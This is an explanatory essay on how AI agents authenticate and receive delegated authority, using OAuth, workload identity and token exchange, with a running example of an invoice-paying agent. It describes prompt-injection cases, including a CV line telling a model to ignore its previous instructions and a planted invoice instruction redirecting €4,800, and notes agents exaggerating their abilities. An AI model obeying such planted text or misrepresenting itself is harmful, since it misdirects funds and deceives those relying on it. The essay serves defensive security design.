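# The limits of authentication and delegation for AI agents acting on protected resources

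## How a program gets permission to use a protected resource

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose actions and carries them out through tools, with limited human supervision. Companies use agents to pay invoices, update customer records and deploy software. Most of this work involves a protected resource, which is data or a service that a program may use only with permission. Agents get that permission from systems designed for websites, phone apps and scheduled jobs, where a person or fixed code determines what to request.

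Those systems do three separate jobs. Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorization determines whether to allow the request. Delegation transfers some of one party's authority to another, as when an employee lets a scheduling app read her work calendar. A principal is any person, organization or program to which a system attributes actions and authority. A credential is whatever a program presents to prove its identity or authority, such as a key, a certificate or a token.

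### An ordinary OAuth flow

*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012), an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines the usual way to delegate access on the web. Before OAuth, a person who wanted an outside application to reach her data often had to give it her password. The application stored the password and could reach everything the password protected. To revoke that application's access, she had to change the password, which shut out all the others too.

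OAuth replaces the shared password with a token. Hardt's example is a user who wants a printing service to print photos that she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She is the resource owner, the printing service is the client, and the machine that holds the photos is the resource server. The fourth role belongs to the authorization server, which the photo site trusts to log users in and issue tokens. When the flow runs through a browser, it goes like this:

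1. The printing service sends the user's browser to the authorization server, together with its own identifier, the access it wants and an address for the reply.
2. The authorization server authenticates the user, usually with a login page, and establishes whether she grants or denies the request.
3. If she grants it, the authorization server sends her browser back to the printing service with an authorization code. The code works once, and Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of ten minutes.
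4. The printing service sends the code directly to the authorization server and authenticates itself.
5. The authorization server checks the code and returns an access token, a string that represents the permission.
6. The printing service presents the token to the resource server, which checks it and returns the photos.

The authorization server authenticates the user at step 2 and the client at step 4. The user also delegates access at step 2, when she agrees, and the token carries the result of her agreement to the resource server, which was not involved in that step. She gives her password only to the authorization server.

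An access token's scope is the named class of operations that it permits, such as "read photos". OAuth leaves each authorization server to define its own scopes. A token also has a lifetime, which is one hour in Hardt's sample response. The authorization server may also issue a refresh token, which the client can use to get new access tokens of the same or narrower scope without sending the user through the login page again. Many access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them.

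*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft revision of the standard, lists what a resource server must check when it receives a token. The token must be unexpired, authorize access to the requested resource, and have the appropriate scope. The request must also meet any other policy requirements, which the draft leaves to the resource server to define. The draft also explains that OAuth was meant to simplify policy evaluation, which each resource server traditionally did on every call. Under OAuth, the authorization server evaluates policies when it creates a token, and a resource server can then rely on that token.

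### Decision points and enforcement points

A policy is the rule that determines whether a system should allow a given request in a given context. The context is the set of facts outside the request that the policy depends on, such as the time, the state of the resource or what the requester did earlier. Larger systems often split the work of applying a policy between two components. According to the *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, a policy decision point computes access decisions by evaluating the applicable policies, and a policy enforcement point enforces those decisions when somebody requests a protected resource. In the photo example, the authorization server makes its decision before it issues the token, and the resource server enforces that decision each time the printing service calls.

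An organization can also have a decision point check every request. Gazitt, Brossard and Tulshibagwale's *Authorization API 1.0* defines a common format for messages between the decision point and the enforcement point, which allows or blocks the request. The enforcement point sends a subject, an action, a resource and, optionally, a context. The decision point returns true or false, and if it returns false, the enforcement point must block the request. In one example, the enforcement point checks whether Alice can view document 123 at 16:30 on a particular Tuesday. The implementer chooses the policy and the language for writing it. Members of the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for digital identity, approved the specification by 81 votes to 1, with 25 abstentions (OpenID Foundation, *Authorization API 1.0 Final Specification Approved*, 2026).

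### What an agent adds

An agent looks like any other client to a resource server. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, starts from this similarity and treats established OAuth practice as a sound base for agents. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between language models and outside services. OAuth is the primary method for authorizing agents in MCP, according to *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a NIST concept paper. An agent that calls a payment service may therefore hold the same kind of token as the printing service.

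The printing service makes its requests through code that its developers wrote in advance, so a user who presses a button gets the operation behind that button. An agent instead uses a language model to pick each action at run time. It takes in instructions, uses them to fetch more material, passes the results to the model and may then act. Booth and colleagues describe this as a loop that can run several times before the agent returns an answer.

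An agent's input is also less precise than a button press. South gives the example of a user who uploads a scanned invoice with a voice command, or forwards a long email thread with an instruction attached. The agent has to work out what the user wants and how much authority the user meant to give it. Much of the material comes from people outside the organization. And an agent may give part of the job to another agent, which starts a delegation chain, in which each principal delegates to the next.

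All of this strains the photo-printing flow's assumptions, starting with the presence of a person at step 2. OAuth also has a grant that doesn't need that person, for clients that act under an arrangement made beforehand. Where a user does have to consent, South expects agents to produce thousands of authorization requests and users to start approving them by reflex. Long tasks are a related problem because they can outlast the first access token and continue after the user has left.

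Another assumption is that the client behaves predictably. Someone who grants "read photos" to a printing service has a fair idea of what the service will do with that access. It is harder to predict what an agent will do, because the same model can produce different outputs from the same input (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, *AI Identity*, 2026). Booth and colleagues ask their readers how to establish least privilege, the practice of giving a program only the access its task requires, when nobody can fully predict at deployment which actions the task will involve.

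The flow also assumes one hop of delegation, from the user to the client. Otsuka and colleagues judge that OAuth handles a single hop well but lacks a way to chain several.

Otsuka and colleagues hold that identity infrastructure for agents needs to be designed from first principles. But South finds that OAuth works well inside a single trust domain, such as one company's internal tools, as long as the agent works while the user is present. The problems arise, in his view, when agents work across organizations, run asynchronously or have a great deal of autonomy.

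### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Agents read material from strangers, and an attacker can plant text in it to make an agent follow the attacker's instructions. This is called prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment tool that asks a language model to score CVs. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve him for interview. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no access to the tool and only writes something that it will later process.

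The title of David C's article refers to an older attack, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command in the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which make the database treat the user's text purely as data. A language model has no such separation, because it receives the developer's instructions and the candidate's CV as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (here a fragment of a word, not an access token). Training and careful marking of outside text can make an attack harder, but David C thinks it quite possible that nothing will ever stop prompt injection completely.

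A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its legitimate authority for someone else's purpose. The term comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code, collected statistics on its own use. To let it write the statistics file, the staff gave it permission to write to any file in its home directory, which also held the company's billing records. The compiler let users name a file for debugging output, and one user entered the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it, and the billing information was lost.

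Hardy found no faulty line of code. He argues that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", the user who started it and the company that installed it, and could not indicate which authority it was using for a given write. He rejects patches such as checking for the billing file by name, because the directory held other sensitive files and some requests to write there might be legitimate. He instead proposes using a capability, an object that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the debugging file, and the compiler would use only that capability to write the output.

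The fix worked because every write in the compiler had one proper source of authority, which a programmer could identify in advance. An agent's model chooses actions as it reads, and its input contains both the user's request and the stranger's text. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises builders to limit what a misled model can do.

### The invoice agent

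Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. A finance manager has completed the OAuth flow on the company's behalf. The agent is the client, the payment service is the resource server, and the agent holds a valid access token with the scope "create_payments". Company policy allows payments of up to €5,000 to approved suppliers if there is a matching purchase order, which is the company's record of what it ordered and at what price.

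One of the invoices the agent reads contains a planted instruction to pay €4,800 to a different account. The amount is within the limit, but the account does not belong to an approved supplier, so the payment would break the policy.

The set-up is deliberately simple, with one company, one agent and one hop of delegation, close to the conditions in which South finds that OAuth works well. The agent is also a confused deputy in Hardy's sense, because its authority to pay comes from the company but the instruction comes from whoever wrote the hidden text. David C relays a design rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Applied strictly, the rule would prevent this agent from doing its job of paying invoices, because it would lose the power to pay as soon as it opened one from a supplier.

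Attackers have already tried something similar. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The emails, sent mostly to financial controllers, carried fake invoices for about $88,000 and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire. They also contained an instruction for email-reading agents, hidden from human readers in white one-pixel text and special Unicode characters. A few months earlier, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

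### Identity, request and execution binding

Anyone who later examines the €4,800 payment will have several questions. One is who allowed the agent to make payments at all, which is a question about delegation. Another is whether this payment met the policy, which is for the decision point. The others are about bindings, which are evidence that ties two things together so that nobody can swap one of them unnoticed. These distinctions follow *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026), which separates evidence about an agent's identity from evidence about its authorization and about what it finally executed.

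Identity binding is evidence that ties a message or a key to a particular agent. It shows whether the payment request came from the company's invoice agent, another program in the building, or an outsider with a copied token.

Request binding is evidence that ties an authorization decision to one exact request. For the invoice agent, that request includes the payee's account number, the amount and the purchase order. An approval to send €4,800 to the real supplier should not authorize sending €4,800 to any other account.

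Execution binding is evidence that the action a system carries out is the one it authorized. This is checked last, after the decision point has approved a payment, for example, and the payment service has sent the money. The check is then whether the money went to the approved account in the approved amount.

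## What an agent's credential proves

Companies had to identify their own software to other systems long before they used agents, and identity binding for agents builds on the same methods. A workload is a running piece of software that connects to other systems on its own, such as a scheduled job, a web service or the invoice agent.

The simplest way to identify a workload is to put a secret, such as an API key, in its configuration file. Anyone who copies the file gets the key, which often works until someone replaces it. *Workload Identity Practices* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes the industry's move to having the platform that runs the workload confirm the workload's identity to an identity provider, which then issues credentials for other systems. The workload no longer has to manage its own secret.

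### How a workload gets an identity

SPIFFE, the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone, is an open standard for this arrangement. A SPIFFE identifier consists of a trust domain, usually the organization's domain name, and a path such as "finance/invoice-agent". Any program could type that text, so SPIFFE pairs it with a signed document, often a certificate. In SPIRE, the standard's reference implementation, the process goes roughly like this:

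1. An administrator writes a registration rule. It might give the identifier "finance/invoice-agent" to any process that runs from a certain software image under a certain account.
2. The workload starts and asks a helper program on the same machine for its identity. It needs no password.
3. The helper asks the operating system or container platform about the process that is calling, and compares the answers with the rule.
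4. If they match, a central server signs a certificate that contains the identifier and a public key. The matching private key stays on the machine.
5. The helper fetches a new certificate before the old one expires, which by default happens after an hour.

When the agent connects to the payment service, the service checks that an authority it trusts signed the certificate and that the certificate is still valid. The agent also signs part of the opening exchange with its private key, which shows that it didn't just copy someone else's certificate. If the payment service identifies itself in the same way, the connection uses mutual TLS.

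How much an agent's credential proves depends on the registration rule. For example, a rule that matches everything running under the finance department's account gives every program there the same identity.

An agent's credential also doesn't prove what the agent is permitted to do. The IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026), a draft on identifying workloads across different systems, shows an enforcement point in the path of each message and an optional decision point beside it. But it leaves all the details of policy and message authorization out of scope.

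### Agents that a service has never seen

Registration rules are manageable when one organization runs both the workload and the service that checks it. But the invoice agent may run on a vendor's platform and call a third company's payment service. Carleton's *Workload Authorization Grant* (August 2026 draft) explains that this arrangement tends to lead the vendor's customer to use one credential for all its agents. The platform may host many agents for each customer, one per channel, repository or pipeline, and the employee who creates an agent usually isn't the person allowed to set up credentials at the outside service.

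Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a product announcement, lists problems that arise when agents share a key. A service can't tell which agent is calling, agents often get more access than they need, and cutting off one agent means replacing the key for all of them.

The Workload Authorization Grant (WAG) is meant to give each agent its own credentials without a registration step for each one. Engineers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Okta, Defakto Security and Ping Identity wrote the current draft, Carleton and Campbell's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026). For the invoice agent, the steps would be:

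1. An administrator sets up the payment service's authorization server, once, to trust the agent platform.
2. An employee creates the invoice agent on the platform. Nobody has to notify the payment service.
3. The platform signs a short-lived grant that names the agent. In Carleton's example the grant lasts five minutes.
4. The agent presents the grant to the authorization server, which checks the platform's signature. The server must not turn the agent away merely because it is new.
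5. The authorization server applies its own policy and, if the policy allows, returns an access token.

WAG leaves permission decisions to the payment service, which makes them at step 5. In the August version, the platform can add properties to the grant, such as a group or a role, and each service keeps its own mapping from properties to permissions. Carleton specifies that "possession of a Property is not itself authorization". For example, the platform might assert that the agent belongs to accounts payable, and the payment service's administrator would decide whether accounts payable gets "create_payments", but neither would look at a particular payment.

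Anthropic's *Identity token reference* documents a token of this kind. Claude Tag, an assistant that works in shared Slack channels, uses it to identify itself to outside systems. Its main fields are:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Anthropic's identity service for agents, the same for every customer |
| Subject | One agent in one organization |
| Audience | The system that should accept the token |
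| Expiry | Ten minutes after issue |
| Token ID | A unique value for this token |
| Tenant | The customer's organization ID |
| Slack channel | The channel in which the agent is working, where there is one |

The token has no fields for groups, roles, scope or the person behind the request. Because all customers share one issuer, a valid signature proves only that Anthropic issued the token. (The August draft would have required a separate issuer for each customer.) A server that checks the signature, issuer, audience and expiry but not the subject could let in another company's agents, and standard software libraries don't check the subject by themselves. The administrator has to tick a box confirming that the server makes this check, according to Anthropic's *Connect an authorization server*, but no automatic test follows.

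Carleton and Campbell describe their WAG text as early and exploratory, and it has no formal standing at the IETF, so Anthropic is being generous when it calls WAG an open standard. Even so, the monitoring company Datadog and the analytics company PostHog accept WAG in their MCP servers, and CVS Health uses it to connect agents to its internal MCP servers. *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that support is in public beta for Claude Tag but still in private beta for Claude Managed Agents, Anthropic's service for hosting agents.

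### Stolen tokens

WAG replaces long-lived shared keys with short-lived credentials, but a thief who copies a credential can still use it until it expires. The grant in the August draft is a bearer token. Carleton lists proof of possession (evidence that the caller also holds a certain key) as an open issue.

Two OAuth extensions let a client prove that it holds the private key tied to its token. With one of them, mutual TLS, the client presents a certificate when it asks for a token, and the authorization server ties the token to a hash of that certificate. The resource server later checks that the certificate on the connection has the same hash. A thief who has the token but not the certificate's private key can't open a connection that passes this check.

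DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession, does the same job without client certificates. The client creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. With every request, the client sends a DPoP proof, a small message signed with the private key. The proof covers the request's method and address but not its body. The resource server checks the signature and confirms that the token is tied to that key.

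The Salesloft Drift thefts of August 2025 show what an attacker can do with stolen bearer tokens. Drift was a website chatbot that many companies had connected to Salesforce, where they kept customer records. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that from August 8 to at least August 18 an attacker used stolen Drift OAuth tokens to export large amounts of data from those companies' Salesforce accounts. The attacker then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Cloudflare, an affected customer, found 104 of its API tokens in the stolen data and replaced them all. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens on August 20.

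Salesforce received valid tokens that it had issued to a real application, and nothing in a bearer token could show that somebody else was presenting it. If each token had been tied to a private key, the copied tokens would have been useless without that key. But according to Salesloft, the attacker took the tokens from Drift's cloud environment, and could also have stolen any private keys stored beside them. The protection is much stronger when the keys are kept in separate hardware that signs messages but never releases the keys.

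As another precaution, Claude Tag uses a proxy outside the agent's sandbox, the closed environment in which the agent runs. The proxy exchanges the identity token for an access token, which it attaches to outgoing requests. Anthropic says Claude can see neither token, so a planted instruction to email one to a stranger would fail.

### Key, code, operator or instance

Suppose the invoice agent's token is tied to a key and the key is safe. The payment service can verify that the caller holds the key, but it relies on the issuer for everything else. *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) points out that possession of a key does not establish who is operating an agent or which code it is running. Someone who compromises the key could run different software under the agent's name.

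The Binding Agent ID (BAID) system makes an agent's code part of its identity. The agent's identifier combines a cryptographic commitment to its program, a hash of its security configuration, the user's ID and a readable name. If the program changed, it would no longer match the commitment. The user registers the agent on a blockchain, where others can look it up.

The agent authenticates with a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and proves that the program produced a given output from given inputs. The proof can keep the inputs private. BAID first proves that a fresh image of the operator's face is close enough to the registered one, and then that the local configuration matches the hash on the blockchain. It then proves each step of the agent's work. Each new proof includes a check of the previous one, so nobody can drop or reorder a step. For responses from a remote language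 model, the agent also proves that the data came over an authenticated connection to the provider's server.

Lin and colleagues built a prototype and report that a verifier can check a proof in milliseconds. Registering an agent used about 508,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computing work, and registering a user used about 390,000. The face check is poorly suited to an invoice agent that runs overnight, because it could show who started the agent but not who, if anyone, was watching when it paid.

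Goswami proposes a lighter approach in a draft on an "Agentic JWT" (a JWT is a common format for signed tokens). The agent's identity would include a checksum of its system prompts, tools and configuration, so changing a prompt or adding a tool would produce a different identity.

The model itself is harder to identify. The documented fields of Anthropic's token don't include a model or version, so the agent's identity could stay the same after an upgrade. BAID can show that a response came from a provider's server, but the provider still controls which model runs there. A Claude Tag identity also doesn't identify a single running instance. Its subject corresponds to a Slack channel, so two conversations in the same channel have the same subject.

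China has built a system that identifies the person or organization responsible for an agent but hides that identity from businesses. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) calls the method split-knowledge binding. A person proves her identity to a service of the Ministry of Public Security with a face check. The ministry gives a second agency, the State Information Center, only a reference number for her. She then registers each agent's public key with the Center. The ministry can link the number to her name and the Center can link it to her agents, but neither alone can link her name to an agent. For a company, a business registration agency takes the ministry's place.

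The agent's credential proves to the service being called only that the agent has a verified principal. To identify the principal, a legal authority has to compel the Center to release the number and then compel the ministry to match it to an identity. This separation is organizational, and He and colleagues concede that a state able to compel both agencies can identify the principal. They include the system's developers and operators, wrote before a launch planned for the third quarter of 2026, and report no operating data.

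The scheme can also fail to identify which agent acted. Services that require accountability get a fresh proof with every call and keep a record of it. But sub-agents that share their parent's connector to the system also share its key pair, so their signatures and proofs are indistinguishable from the parent's. If the invoice agent had one sub-agent for reading invoices and another for sending payments, the record would show that one of the three agents paid €4,800, but not which one. Separate connectors would solve this, but each sub-agent would then need its own registration step.

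Even when a credential can be traced to a name, that name may belong to the wrong person. The face check happens once per person, so someone paid to pass it can register any number of agents for the payer. He et al. expect a black market in such registrations, as real-name systems have produced before.

*AgentDID* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent can misrepresent itself even after authenticating correctly. It cites the security company Trustwave's analysis of the Agent2Agent protocol, in which agents advertise their abilities on "Agent Cards". An agent with a genuine identity can exaggerate its abilities on its card and attract tasks that should have gone to others. AgentDID therefore lets one agent ask another for evidence of its current state, such as its context and workload, before they work together. On an Ethereum test network, the operations took seconds and cost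 less than a dollar. This check could catch an agent that lies about being available, but an agent that is available and capable, and says so truthfully, could still be about to pay the wrong account.

### The injected invoice agent passes

When the invoice agent reads the hidden instruction and requests the €4,800 payment, its certificate is valid and it holds the right private key. Its platform will sign a WAG grant for it, and the payment service will find the correct subject in the grant. The checksum of the agent's prompts, tools and configuration hasn't changed, because the attacker's text arrived in an invoice. BAID could prove that the registered program ran, that it received a genuine response from the model and that it acted on that response. The Chinese system would trace the agent to the company that owns it.

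All of these results are correct. The caller is the company's invoice agent, and the attacker didn't have to steal a token or impersonate anyone. Hiding the token from the model doesn't help either, because the proxy still attaches it to the payment request.

Lin and colleagues argue that verifying the operator protects against command injection attacks that hijack an agent to make unauthorized purchases. Verification can stop a stranger from operating the agent, but in such an attack the rightful owner is operating it, and the stranger has only written a document the agent reads.

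The agent's token for paying €4,800 to the real supplier would differ from its token for paying the attacker only in the timestamps and the token ID, and the agent could even use one token for both. A check that considers only identity therefore has to accept both payments or reject both.

### What identity makes possible

The company still needs identity to investigate the missing money. If 50 agents share one API key, the payment service's log shows only that key, and an investigator has to work out which agent used it. If each agent has its own identity, the log can show which one paid. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* notes that Claude's actions under its own service accounts also appear in the logs of each connected system. But the identity token doesn't show which employee asked for the action, so the investigator would have to find that out elsewhere, perhaps in the Slack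 thread.

The company will then want to stop that agent and leave the other 49 running. Under WAG, the platform can stop signing grants for it, but existing grants and access tokens work until they expire. With a five-minute grant and a one-hour access token, the agent could keep sending payments for up to 65 minutes. The delay is shorter with Claude Tag's identity tokens, which nobody can revoke but which expire after ten minutes. In the Chinese system, revocation takes effect the next time the service demands a proof for a call.

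Identity also lets a service apply different rules to agents and people. The payment service might let a clerk add a new supplier but allow the invoice agent to pay only existing ones. It can't do this when the agent logs in with the clerk's credentials, because it can't tell the two apart.

The rules for an agent can also be looser. In Claude Tag, an employee who has no access to a code repository can ask Claude to read it, provided the channel's settings give Claude access. Anthropic calls this unusual but necessary when several people direct one agent, and suggests limiting each channel to what its least-privileged member may see. It also plans to add a check that would let Claude act only if both the channel's settings and the requesting user's own permissions allowed it. That check needs information about the user that the identity token doesn't carry. WAG doesn't supply it either, because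 the draft covers only agents that act on their own behalf.

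## What a delegation grants and what it leaves undecided

An agent with its own identity may still act for someone else. When a finance manager asks the invoice agent to pay a supplier, the payment service may need to identify both of them, because the agent sends the request on the manager's authority. Some arrangements identify only the manager to the service, and others identify both.

### Impersonation and delegation

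The easiest way to let an agent act for a user is to give it the user's own token. The service then treats every request the agent makes as the user's. South points out that services often log these requests as the user's too, so nobody can later tell which ones the agent made.

*Agent Authorization use cases and gap analysis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, gives an example of the trouble this causes. Charlie lets a research agent use his subscription to a database of academic papers. The agent downloads hundreds of papers for a literature review. The database operator's systems misclassify the downloads as scraping or an attack and lock the account, so Charlie loses access too.

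OAuth Token Exchange is a standard way to swap one token for another. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (2020), distinguish two uses of it, impersonation and delegation. For the invoice agent, an exchange would go like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a subject token, which represents the finance manager.
2. The agent can also send an actor token, which represents the agent itself.
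3. The authorization server validates the tokens and applies its own policy. The manager's token may have a "may_act" field that identifies who may act for her.
4. The authorization server returns a new token for the payment service.

If the agent sends only the subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies only the manager, so the payment service can't distinguish the agent from her. This is safer than replaying her original token, because the authorization server can give the new one a narrower scope or a shorter lifetime. Under delegation, the new token identifies both the manager and the agent. To get it, the agent must send an actor token along with the subject token, and the authorization server may still decline to issue it.

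### What the payment service can read

Once decoded, a delegated token for the invoice agent might look like this:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.example",
  "exp": 1796472000,
  "scope": "create_payments",
  "sub": "finance.manager@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "invoice-agent" }
}
```

The company's authorization server issued this token ("iss") for use at the payment service ("aud"), and it expires at noon UTC on December 5, 2026 ("exp"). The "sub" field identifies the principal whose authority is being used, the finance manager. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the agent using that authority. The payment service can use these two fields to log both names and apply stricter rules to the agent than to the manager.

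The token has no payee, amount or purchase order. It doesn't show that the manager asked for any particular payment, or that she has seen the invoice. The token carries her name because she delegated to the agent at some point, and her name would be there for the attacker's €4,800 payment too.

Deployments use even the existing fields in different ways. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a 2026 draft, reports that they represent the actor inconsistently and fall back on proprietary conventions. The draft would give each field a fixed meaning, so that one always identifies the registered client, another the authorizing principal and another the actor.

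### Adding the user's signature and the agent's description

In Token Exchange, the payment service relies on the authorization server for the fact that the manager delegated anything. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose that the user sign the delegation herself. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that handles user logins, and their scheme uses three tokens:

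| Token | Who issues it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| User's ID token | The login provider | Information about the user, as in an everyday login |
| Agent-ID token | The login provider, after the user registers the agent | The agent's identifier and, optionally, its abilities and limitations |
| Delegation token | The user, who signs it | References to the other two tokens, the limits on the agent's authority and an expiry time |

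A service checks the signature on the delegation token and confirms that the tokens it refers to are genuine. The delegation token can also carry a summary of the agent's goal and an address for audit logs.

One example shows why the agent's description matters. A physician uses an agent in a telemedicine portal. The agent logs in with ordinary credentials and can process only text, but one patient's record includes a video assessment by a specialist. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the agent's token had listed its limitations, the portal could have requested a human review of the video.

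South and colleagues also recommend expressing the limits as machine-readable rules about resources, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different settings, and a prompt injection can override an instruction that exists only in a prompt. Plain language is still convenient, so a user might write that the agent can use the directories for one project but not the financial folders. A language model would turn that into an explicit list for the user to correct and approve before it took effect. They leave the reliability of the translation for later work.

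Rules of this kind still hold when somebody tricks the model. The invoice agent could not open personnel files even if it tried to follow a hidden instruction to do so. But it needs access to the payment service, which is the resource the attacker wants.

*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025), an individual proposal and not an OpenID Foundation standard, would put more of this information into standard token fields. Some would identify the agent's type, model, provider and running instance, including details that Anthropic's identity token lacks. Another required field would identify whoever most recently delegated authority to the agent. The proposal also has fields for a delegation's purpose and constraints. But the purpose is free text, and "Pay supplier invoices" describes the invoice agent's work equally well whether or not it is reading the attacker's invoice.

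### Planning a picnic

All these tokens assume that a user has already agreed to something. Chen and colleagues use the example of a picnic to show how hard it can be to get a user's meaningful agreement when an agent works for more than a few minutes.

On Monday morning, Alice asks her assistant to plan a picnic for Saturday. The assistant checks her calendar and the weather forecast, then looks for a suitable park. On Tuesday afternoon, it finds one and asks Alice for permission to book a spot and add the event to her calendar.

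The consent screen lists two scopes, "parks.book" and "calendar.write", and doesn't mention the picnic. OAuth relies on the user to remember why she is seeing the screen, which is reasonable if she pressed a button a second ago. By Tuesday, Alice may wonder why an app is suddenly requesting permission to book a park, and she has little to help her tell the request from phishing. OAuth has no standard way for the assistant to attach a verifiable explanation that the authorization server could show her.

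Alice can only grant or deny the request. She may want to know which park the assistant chose and whether there is a fee, but the authorization server can't pause the flow while she asks. She has to either deny the request, which makes the task fail, or approve the booking without those details.

Suppose Alice then wants to cancel the picnic because of rain. OAuth's revocation standard revokes one token at a time, so the application would have to keep its own record of which tokens were issued for the picnic. If the assistant uses the same calendar token for another job, revoking that token stops the other job too.

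Alice might also have set a limit on Monday, such as a maximum fee of $30. OAuth provides no common way to carry that limit to Tuesday's booking and check the price against it. The Rich Authorization Requests extension can express an amount and a recipient, but the assistant has to know both when it asks for permission.

Chen and colleagues don't expect OAuth to interpret Alice's wishes or manage the assistant's work. A better consent screen would solve part of the problem, since it could show her the park and the price. It would not help her cancel one task or help the park's booking system enforce a limit she set the day before.

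The gap between consent and action is much longer for the invoice agent. The finance manager went through the OAuth flow once, perhaps months before the attacker wrote the invoice.

### Grant-layer authority and execution-layer evidence

Chen and colleagues distinguish grant-layer authority from execution-layer evidence. Grant-layer authority is the permissions the user grants at the time of authorization, such as permission to book parks. Execution-layer evidence is a verifiable record, made when the agent takes a critical action, that the user agreed to the details of that action. For Alice, this record would prove that she approved a spot at Sunnyvale Park for $25 on a certain date. OAuth has many ways to express grant-layer authority but no standard for producing or checking execution-layer evidence.

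The name is slightly misleading. Chen and colleagues want the park's system to verify this evidence before the booking takes effect, so the evidence can't show what the system did afterwards. It ties Alice's approval to one exact request, which makes it a form of request binding. Execution binding would also need evidence that the system booked that spot and charged that price.

A person also has to be available to approve the details. That's fine for a picnic, but a company that uses an agent to pay hundreds of invoices does so partly to spare the manager from confirming each one. For cases like this, Chen and colleagues ask only that the system carrying out an action be able to verify the policy or earlier consent behind it, along with any limits attached. OAuth has no standard for that either.

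Even a fresh approval may not come from a person, because an agent that controls a browser can click "Approve" itself. Chen and colleagues therefore want approvals to use something the agent can't operate, such as a prompt on the user's phone or a fingerprint scan.

### Narrowing authority along a chain

So far the manager has delegated to one agent. If that agent passes part of the job to another, attenuation should ensure that each delegation keeps or reduces the authority and never adds to it. In symbols:

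scope_k ⊆ scope_(k−1), for every delegation k = 1, 2, 3, …

Here scope_0 is the authority of the principal at the start of the chain, and scope_k is the authority that remains after the k-th delegation. The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. A spending limit fits this definition if we treat it as the set of all payments within the limit, so that payments of up to €5,000 are a subset of payments of up to €50,000.

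Suppose the invoice agent uses a payment agent to match invoices with purchase orders, and the payment agent uses a transfer agent to send the money:

| k | Holder | scope_k |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finance manager | Read invoices and purchase orders; add suppliers; pay up to €50,000 |
| 1 | Invoice agent | Read invoices and purchase orders; pay up to €5,000 |
| 2 | Payment agent | Read purchase orders; pay up to €5,000 |
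| 3 | Transfer agent | Pay up to €5,000 |

The permissions in each row are a subset of those in the row above. The transfer agent can't add a supplier, even though the manager can, because the invoice agent never had that permission to pass on. An attacker who takes over the transfer agent can't read the company's invoices or make a payment of €20,000.

The subset condition is easy to satisfy without much benefit. A set is a subset of itself, so a chain complies even if every agent passes on everything it has. The condition also compares each delegation only with the one before it, so two sub-agents could each receive the whole of a shared budget and together overspend it.

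Some component has to check the condition. *SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) assigns this check to a central service that contains no language model, so a prompt injection can't mislead it. Only the service can sign delegation tokens, and before signing one it checks that the new scope is a subset of the old. Patil acknowledges that the guarantee depends on the service being implemented correctly.

Patil also found that scopes alone were too coarse, because an agent can stay within its scope and still call an operation it shouldn't. In SentinelAgent, each token therefore carries a list of permitted calls, and a proxy blocks everything else. Other checks compare the wording of a sub-task with the user's original intent and restrict the types of output an agent may produce. On a benchmark of 516 scenarios, the combined checks caught all 150 attacks and raised no false alarms. The intent check alone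 was much weaker and caught 3 of the 23 malicious sub-tasks that Patil rephrased to sound harmless.

In that situation, Patil relies on the other checks to limit the damage. Those checks would not limit it much here, because creating a payment is the one call the transfer agent must be able to make.

### Why a record of the chain does not narrow it

Token Exchange can record a whole chain. The authorization server nests "act" fields, with the current actor outermost and the earliest innermost. In the example, the manager would be the subject and the transfer agent the current actor. The payment agent would appear inside the transfer agent's entry, and the invoice agent inside that.

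But Jones and colleagues specify that a resource server must base its access decision only on the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". Their entries list identities but not scopes, so the payment service can identify which agents handled the job but not what each was allowed to do.

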